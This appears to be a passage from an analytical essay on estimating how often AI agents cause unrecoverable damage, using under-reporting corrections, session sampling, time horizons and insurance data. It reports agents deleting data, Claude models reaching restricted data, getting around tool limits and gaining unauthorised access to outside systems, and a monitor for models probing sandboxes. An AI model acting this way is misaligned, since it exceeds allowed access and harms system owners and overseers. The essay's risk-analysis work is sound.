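Here x is the logarithm of the loss minus the logarithm of $1 million. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues assume that x follows an exponential distribution, which means that losses in dollars follow a power law. An invented example with 1,000 losses illustrates the effect.

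| Size of loss | All losses | Reporting probability | Public losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| Over $100 million | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Losses over $100 million make up 1% of all losses but 11% of the public ones. An analyst who sees only the public losses can estimate the full set by assuming that it follows a power law. Under that assumption, any shortage of small losses relative to the curve is due to under-reporting. When de Fontnouvelle and colleagues made this correction, their estimate of the capital a bank would need to cover such losses fell significantly.

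The correction depends on the assumed curve, because the same public losses could come from a different curve with different reporting. It also requires the hidden thresholds to be independent of loss size, which would be false if the banks with the largest losses were the best at hiding them.

The current model excludes most recovered accidents because a quick repair usually keeps their cost well below $1 million. An analyst could instead measure size by the number of records an agent deleted, and fit separate curves to recovered and permanent accidents, but still could not determine the ratio p_U/p_R from those curves. If people reported recovered accidents of every size a twentieth as often, G(x) would be a twentieth as large in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. The factor would cancel, leaving the distribution of public sizes unchanged.

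The bank model avoids this problem because its G(x) approaches 1 as x increases, which means that sufficiently large losses are assumed to always become public. That assumption may be reasonable for a bank that loses $500 million, but not for recovered accidents, because a company can restore a very large database overnight without telling anyone.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Analysts can do the same with two lists of accidents. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ accidents and share m of them, the estimated total is

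N = n₁n₂/m

If one list has 60 accidents, another has 50, and 20 are on both, the estimated total is 150. Applying the method separately to recovered and permanent accidents would give an estimate of q that allows for under-reporting. The method requires that the analyst can match accidents correctly across the lists, that being on one list doesn't make an accident more likely to be on the other, and that all accidents of the same kind have about the same chance of being on a list.

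Public collections of agent accidents violate the last two conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 accidents, of which 50 are dramatic and have an 80% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 950 are quiet and have a 1% chance. Each list will have about 50 accidents, and about 32 of them will be on both. The formula would estimate a total of 76, because the lists share most of their dramatic accidents and contain almost none of the quiet ones. Estimating the two groups separately would help in principle, but the lists would share only 0.1 quiet accidents on average, so there would usually be no matches and the formula would divide by zero.

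Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their 602 candidates. They warn that these duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events were never disclosed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples. Overlapping sources also affect the two bank-loss databases. In both, the median American loss is $6 million and a quarter of losses exceed $17 million, but this agreement is weak evidence that either database is complete, because the vendors drew on similar news sources.

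Reporting can cover accidents well when many people are able to report them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports. For agents, a cloud provider's support tickets and a company's own session logs could be two fairly independent lists of accidents. A recovered accident would be on both lists only if the owner asked the provider for help, so accidents that people repaired with their own backups would still be missing.

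### Complete samples of sessions

A random sample of all agent sessions avoids the reporting problem, because permanent and recovered accidents have the same chance of being included. An AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could draw one from its own logs, with its customers' permission. All the recovered accidents in the sample would be counted, as long as the people or models reading the logs can recognise them. In the study by Tang and colleagues, human raters checked 30 sessions and gave the automated search an average of 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the failures, so it missed some even when a developer had objected to them.

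The sample would need roughly 190,000 sessions to include 100 cases of damage that was hard to reverse, since such damage occurred about once in 1,900 sessions in that study. Anthropic has already analysed about twice that many sessions for other purposes.

A bigger difficulty is that a session log usually ends before the outcome is known. The developer would have to contact the owners some months later and ask whether they got everything back. To save effort, the developer could contact everyone whose accident looked severe and a random sample of the others, then give the sampled cases more weight to account for those it didn't contact.

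The developer could also use such a sample to estimate p_U/p_R directly, by checking which of the sampled accidents appear in public collections. If 5 of 50 permanent losses and 2 of 2,000 recovered accidents did, the reporting probabilities would be 10% and 0.1%, a ratio of 100. The uncertainty from having only 2 reported recovered accidents would alone put the ratio anywhere from about 30 to 800, so a precise estimate would require many more recovered accidents. But even a rough estimate would be better than the comparison between session logs and file reports, because both probabilities would refer to the same set of accidents.

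### Confidential reporting

Aviation has long collected confidential reports of events that did no harm. Wei and Heim point out that a system meant for learning works poorly if people who report risk a fine, which is why few systems try to combine learning with punishment. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

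A similar scheme for agent accidents would probably bring in reports of many that were quietly repaired. If it raised p_R from 1% to 20% while p_U stayed at 50%, the ratio would fall from 50 to 2.5, and errors in estimating the ratio would do less damage. However, a forecaster could not learn the new ratio from the scheme, and recorded recoveries would rise 20-fold even if agents had not changed. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System warns that its reports can't be used to establish the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

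Confidential reports are more useful for details that public accounts leave out, such as whether a second backup existed or how many hours remained before a deletion became final. Analysts need these details to estimate q for each class of accident. Confidential reporting depends on people recognising that an accident happened and trusting that a report won't hurt them, and both are less likely when a loss is permanent and somebody may be liable for it.

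### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reporting could make permanent harm harder to hide, but the current rules exclude most recovered accidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and all four categories involve harm that has already occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. SB 53's thresholds include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Gomez and colleagues, the law's only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

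The PocketOS deletion would have been far below SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold even if Railway had never recovered the data. A collection of SB 53 reports might eventually be a good record of the very largest losses, but it would contain almost no recovered accidents to compare them with. It would also miss most permanent losses, since one company's lost database rarely costs close to $1 billion.

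European rules for the financial sector are much broader. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets thresholds for computer system failures, including an outage of more than 24 hours, a cost above €100,000 and effects on more than 10% of users. A bank could meet some of these even if it later restored all its data. The bank also has to combine incidents that share a root cause, whereas SB 53 refers to "a single incident".

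Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for AI that also groups incidents by root cause and has a separate criterion for near misses. They tried it on ten cases, one of which was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The harm was minor, but the case counted as an alert under the framework because the consequences could have been severe. Under rules like these, several recovered deletions that involved the same kind of access token could be reportable together, even if none was serious enough to report alone.

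## Longer tasks, wider permissions and changing rates

Even a complete record of accidents covers only past agents. To forecast from it, an analyst has to assume that the ratio of permanent to recovered accidents will stay the same for later agents or change predictably. But agents can now complete much longer tasks, and experienced users approve fewer of their actions in advance. These changes could affect the number of accidents, the share that become permanent, or both.

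### Task horizon and run length

The most widely cited measure of agents' progress is the task horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI evaluation group METR updates with new models, explains the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

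Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks have become too easy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the newest models fail relatively few of them. There are also fewer long tasks than short ones, and the lengths of the long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

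The direction is clear, though the latest values are rough. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At those rates, the doubling time would have fallen from 7.6 months to 3.6.

A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent works alone. METR notes that when agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. Nobody interrupts the agent during METR's tests. The unsupervised run length, which is how long an agent actually works before a person looks at what it did, often matters more for forecasting accidents.

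The closest public measurement of run length is the length of turns in Claude Code. Anthropic compared these turns with METR's five-hour time horizon for Opus 4.5 and found that only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. A forecaster who used the horizon as a run length would have overestimated even that 42-minute figure by a factor of seven. The longest turns had nearly doubled in length over three months but became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, so run lengths can evidently fall while horizons rise. Anthropic suggests that the decline may be due to a rapid influx of users and the return from holiday projects to ordinary work.

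Turn length is only a proxy for supervision. A programmer may watch all of a 40-minute turn, or start several short turns and read none of the results.

### Accidents per task and per hour

Longer tasks cause more accidents per task even if the agent is no less safe. Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 0.001 an hour. The chance of at least one accident in t hours is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^t

This is 0.1% for a one-hour task and 3.9% for a 40-hour task, although the rate per hour is the same. A company that runs its agents for a million hours should expect about 1,000 accidents whether it divides the work into a million short tasks or 25,000 long ones, as long as the agents keep working after an accident.

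People are also using agents for more hours. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At the invented hazard of 0.001 an hour, someone who did this for 50 weeks would have one accident on average.

The forecaster has to specify whether an hourly accident rate counts the hours a person would need for the task or the hours the agent runs. If a task takes a person 40 hours and an agent eight, a 3.9% chance of an accident per task is 0.1% per hour of human work but about 0.5% per hour of the agent's running time. If the agent became twice as fast and its chance of an accident per task stayed the same, the second figure would double.

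### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents fail at tasks the way radioactive atoms decay. If the hazard of failure is constant, the chance of success halves with each additional stretch of task length. With a 50% horizon of H, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. Under this model, an agent reaches 80% success at about a third of its 50% horizon and 99% success at about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes.

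A failed task is usually not an accident, since the agent may just give up or write code that does not work. An agent can also complete its task but delete something on the way, which METR would score as a success. To estimate accidents from failures, a forecaster has to assume how the two are related. Suppose 2% of failures involve an accident, and successes never do. On a task half as long as its horizon, an agent fails 29% of the time, so it has an accident 0.6% of the time. This percentage is the same for any horizon, so if people lengthened tasks exactly in step with agents' horizons, accidents per task would stay level and accidents per hour of human work would fall.

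This result is encouraging, but the 2% could rise as agents get better, because an agent that rarely gets stuck on harmless obstacles spends more of its time in situations where a mistake does damage.

### Whether the hazard is constant

Results on METR's tasks fit the half-life model only loosely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every hour of work carried the same hazard, GPT-5 should have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them.

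The difference affects predictions for longer tasks. The half-life model puts success on a task of twice the horizon at 25%. Suppose instead that a third of these longer tasks have two easy parts, a third have two impossible parts, and a third have two parts with even chances of success. The success rate is then a third of 100% plus a third of 25%, or about 42%. The average hazard falls as tasks get longer because the runs that haven't yet failed are increasingly on easy tasks, even though no single task becomes safer as it goes on.

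A constant hazard also makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* observes that the two horizons have recently diverged after years of moving together, which is inconsistent with a constant hazard. METR considers the long-run trends of the two horizons very similar. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Forecasts of permanent harm concern events much rarer than one in a hundred, so they depend on horizons at success rates above 99%, which METR has not measured.

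METR's evidence compares short tasks with long ones and does not show when in a run the failures happen. The risk of an accident could easily depend on what the agent is doing at the time. An agent might spend nine hours editing files and then an hour deploying the result, and most of the danger could be in that last hour. The risk could also grow during a session if the agent gradually loses track of its instructions. If the hazard rose steadily from 0.0005 to 0.0035 an hour over a 40-hour run, the chance of an accident would be 7.7%, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the starting value would expect 2%.

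A developer could settle this for its own agents by collecting the step-by-step counts that the competing-hazards formula requires.

### Wider permissions

In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

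Approval comes before an action, while an interruption often comes after the action has begun. Interrupting an agent halfway through a bad edit works well because the harness can restore the files, but interrupting it cannot recall an email that has already arrived. A shift from approval towards interruption could therefore prevent as many accidents overall while letting through more permanent ones.

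People are also less involved in complex work. For agents that Anthropic's customers build, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude judged this from the text around each call and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

The 0.8% figure for apparently irreversible actions comes from the same classification. If each tool call independently had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one such action, and a run of 1,000 would contain eight on average. But these actions probably cluster in certain jobs. Nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample were for software engineering, and workflows with many repeated file edits were over-represented. The share could be much higher for agents that mostly send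 messages or place orders. Anthropic also cannot tell production from testing in this data, so some of the apparently irreversible actions may have been simulated.

As agents move into other kinds of work, the overall non-recovery probability q can rise even if the probability for each class of accident stays the same. In the coding sessions discussed earlier, about 10% of the damage to external systems was hard to reverse, compared with about 0.5% of the damage elsewhere. External systems accounted for 3.6% of all damage, so about 0.8% of the total was hard to reverse. If they accounted for 20%, that figure would be 2.4%, and a forecaster using the old average would predict only a third of the hard-to-reverse damage. An accurate forecast would need a separate rate for each class and the new mix of the two.

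### Detection delay and the recovery window

Permanent losses can also multiply while the number of accidents stays the same. Suppose a service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, and the time until someone notices a deletion is exponentially distributed with a mean of m hours. The chance that nobody notices in time is e^(−48/m).

| Mean delay before detection | Share of deletions noticed too late |
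|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.03% |
| 12 hours | 1.8% |
| 24 hours | 13.5% |
| 48 hours | 37% |

Increasing the mean delay from 6 to 24 hours multiplies permanent losses by about 400. An analyst with records only from the first period would have seen recoveries in almost every case, with no sign of how close the delay was to the range where permanent losses rise steeply.

The repair must also be finished within the same window. If it takes 12 hours, the owner must notice the accident within 36 hours. When the mean delay in noticing is 24 hours, this raises the share lost from 13.5% to 22%.

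Even an accurate mean delay can mislead, because the late discoveries matter most. Suppose people notice 95% of deletions after an hour on average and the other 5% after 101 hours on average. The overall mean is still 6 hours, but 3.1% of deletions now miss the window, about 90 times as many as in the first row of the table. Real delays probably resemble this mixture more than a single exponential curve, since people notice a broken website much sooner than a missing archive.

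Longer unsupervised runs add to the delay before anyone notices an accident. If an agent works for 72 hours before anyone looks, and accidental deletions are equally likely at any moment, a third of them will be more than 48 hours old by then. For a 96-hour run, the share is half. Turns of 45 minutes are much too short for this to happen. At present, the greater danger is damage that people overlook when they check the agent's work, or don't find because they never check it.

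### Delays in known cases

When an agent acts on someone else's system, the owner may not find out until the agent's developer does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The model ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction and got around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic notified each agency involved and considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

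The delay before discovery can be far longer than 48 hours. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January. The company came across that set only in August, at least six months after the incident, while preparing material for METR.

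Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding no further cases as serious. Logs can evidently be used to find old accidents, but an accident found after its recovery window has closed still cannot be reversed.

Such a long delay is probably not typical of agent accidents. A search through old transcripts finds mostly events that nobody noticed at the time. The delay is also measured to the date Anthropic learned of the incident, and the affected organisation may have learned of it earlier. A forecaster could use the case to show that delays of months occur, but not to estimate how often.

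Rapid growth distorts records of delay in the other direction. Suppose the use of agents grows 4.5-fold a year, and a certain kind of accident takes six months on average to discover. Most such accidents are recent, so only about 57% of them will have been discovered so far. The average delay among those discovered will be 3.4 months, because the recent accidents that take longest to discover are not yet in the records. An analyst who used 3.4 months in the recovery calculation would underestimate q, most severely for the newest agents.

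### Incidents per unit of use

If agents are becoming more reliable, old accident rates may be too high. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 insurance report by Trout and colleagues, tries to test this for advanced AI in general by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of use from 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and US-focused data on lawsuits. The usage index averages five: users of Google's Gemini, users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts twice. Each series starts at 1 in its first year, normally 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the incident index by the usage index gives 0.196, which means incidents per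 unit of use fell by about 80%.

With any one series left out, the final ratio is between 0.11 and 0.31, so the ratio still falls. It also falls in 35 of the 36 combinations that leave out two series. The exception leaves out the public incidents and the lawsuits, so that only the companies' own disclosures remain, and the ratio rises sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data for 2023.

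These checks cannot correct for what the series measure. The companies' disclosures consist largely of banned accounts, moderated content and reports of child abuse material, so they reflect deliberate misuse and how hard a company looks for it, and have little to do with agents deleting files. The index also mixes harms that happened with harms that someone prevented, so it could fall while q rises.

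The size of the fall depends heavily on which incident count is paired with which measure of AI use. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while spending on models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell 91%. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell about 12%. The database relies on journalists and volunteers, who are unlikely to produce 25 times as many reports just because companies spend 25 times as much. If the true rate had stayed the same but people had become a fifth as likely to report each incident, the database would show the same 80% fall as the combined index. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting is the main bias in that series.

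The paper presents the result as directional, with only three yearly values and no information about the distribution of losses. For agent accidents, the result is weak evidence of improvement and does not justify adjusting past rates downward.

### Rising maximum losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also argues that the largest losses are growing. Its examples begin with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The last examples are a growing number of wrongful-death suits in 2026. None of these cases involves an agent destroying data, and the later amounts are claims or guesses about settlements. The examples support the simpler point that people now rely on AI for more consequential things.

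The largest loss tends to grow as incidents accumulate, so a new record does not prove that the tail has become heavier. Under a power law, the largest of n losses grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). With α = 1.25, as in the earlier example, 3.77 times as many incidents would make the largest loss about 2.9 times as large, even if the distribution stayed the same. To show a change in severity, an analyst has to compare loss sizes in samples collected the same way, and such samples do not yet exist for agents.

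Still, the two trends could easily offset each other. If incidents per unit of use really fell by 80%, expected losses per unit of use would still rise if the average loss per incident grew more than fivefold.

Shared models make large totals more likely. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of companies at once. Simultaneous accidents can also make recovery less likely, because the people needed for it may be busy. Suppose a cloud provider's engineers can restore 10 databases a day, and internal copies expire after three days. If 300 deletions are spread evenly over a year, the engineers can restore them all. If a faulty update causes 300 deletions in an hour, they can restore only 30 before the copies expire, and q rises from zero to 90%. A forecaster could not predict this rise from records of isolated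 accidents, in which a customer like PocketOS had the provider's full attention.

### Evaluations and loss history

Insurers normally start with limited cover, collect claims and adjust the price. Trout and colleagues argue that this is too slow for agents. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can handle doubles about every four months, so losses from a year ago come from agents that could handle tasks about an eighth as long. A customer's risk can also change before the policy is renewed. They recommend that insurers rely more on realistic tests of each customer's system and on information about its safeguards and how much the customer uses it.

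The lead author and several others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and other authors work for QBE Insurance, Generali and the broker Aon. These firms stand to gain from demand for AI insurance, and some from demand for the testing that goes with it. The report finds that incidents per use are falling, which makes agents look insurable, and claims that losses are growing, which makes insurance look necessary. University researchers and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are also listed as authors, although the report states that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim.

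The argument has merit regardless of who makes it. An insurer can rerun a set of tests on a new model within days, but collecting a year of claims data takes a year. The report cites nuclear insurance as a precedent and says it was priced remarkably accurately by the 1970s despite very little loss data. But it puts the cycle of development, deployment and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents, so reactor insurers had much longer to check their estimates before the technology changed.

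Growth in use weakens the objection to relying on loss history. If use grows 4.5-fold a year, as in the report's index, half of all use to date falls within the last five and a half months. A large provider could therefore discard everything older and keep half of its data. But it would lose more than half of its evidence about losses that take a long time to discover, because recent permanent losses are the least likely to have been discovered yet.

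Tests are more up to date than loss records but, like the replays of known accidents, they don't measure how often dangerous situations arise or whether customers' backups work. An old loss record may remain useful for judging backups long after the agent has been replaced, because companies' backup practices improve more slowly than agents do.

### Repairs after accidents

People often fix the weakness that an accident exposed, which makes the old record too pessimistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such repair, a classifier that looks for a model probing or trying to leave its test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Accidents in Anthropic's evaluations before this change are poor evidence of how often similar accidents will happen now.

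The effect on a forecast can be large. In the earlier invented record of 200 recovered deletions, 10 cases with poorly protected backups accounted for 4.29 of the 5.24 implied permanent losses. If every company with that weakness moved its backups somewhere safer and so lowered its q to 0.005, the same as the others, the forecast for an equal number of future accidents would fall to about 1.0. An analyst who still used the old values would predict about five times as many permanent losses.

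Who makes the repair matters more than how good it is. Suppose 1,000 companies keep backups on the same volume as their data, and 10 of them stop after an accident. The other 990 are as exposed as before, so the risk for the group falls by only 1%. Alexey Grigorev's new backups protect only DataTalks.Club. But when a cloud provider such as Railway changes how deletions work, or a developer changes an agent's default settings, the repair reaches every customer at once. An analyst should then treat the accidents before and after the repair as separate records.

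A repair may also stop the common form of an accident but leave a rarer one. Anthropic's monitors found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems in the evaluations they checked. They found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to the compromise of an outside system.

### How people respond to near misses

Recovery can also encourage people to take more risk. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave people accounts of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure through luck. The manager made the same decisions in every account. Participants rated the manager of the lucky mission about the same as the manager of the successful one.

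In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather or wait. Knowing that earlier missions had come through similar conditions unharmed made the danger feel smaller and made participants more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same information about the odds.

The way a near miss is described can reverse the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found (2012) that people became more cautious when an account emphasized how close the disaster had come, and less cautious when it emphasized that no disaster had occurred. Most of their scenarios concerned natural hazards such as hurricanes, and none involved AI agents. Still, the same database recovery could be described as "the provider restored everything" or "the only surviving copy was one we did not know existed", and the second description is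 more likely to make the owner buy another backup.

If a recovered deletion makes a user less careful, it changes the accident rate it was supposed to help estimate. Suppose a repair halves the agent's hazard per hour, but the reassured user gives it three times as many hours of work. Accidents then rise by 50%. If the user also checks the results less often, accidents take longer to detect, which raises q as well.

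This kind of complacency could explain the increase in automatic approval among Claude Code users, but so could justified trust. Experienced users interrupt more, and they may have learned which tasks are safe to delegate. People who had a bad accident may also have stopped using the product, so those who reach 750 sessions may be the luckier ones. Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by comparing each user's approval settings in the weeks before and after they restored a checkpoint, with users who had no accident as a control group.
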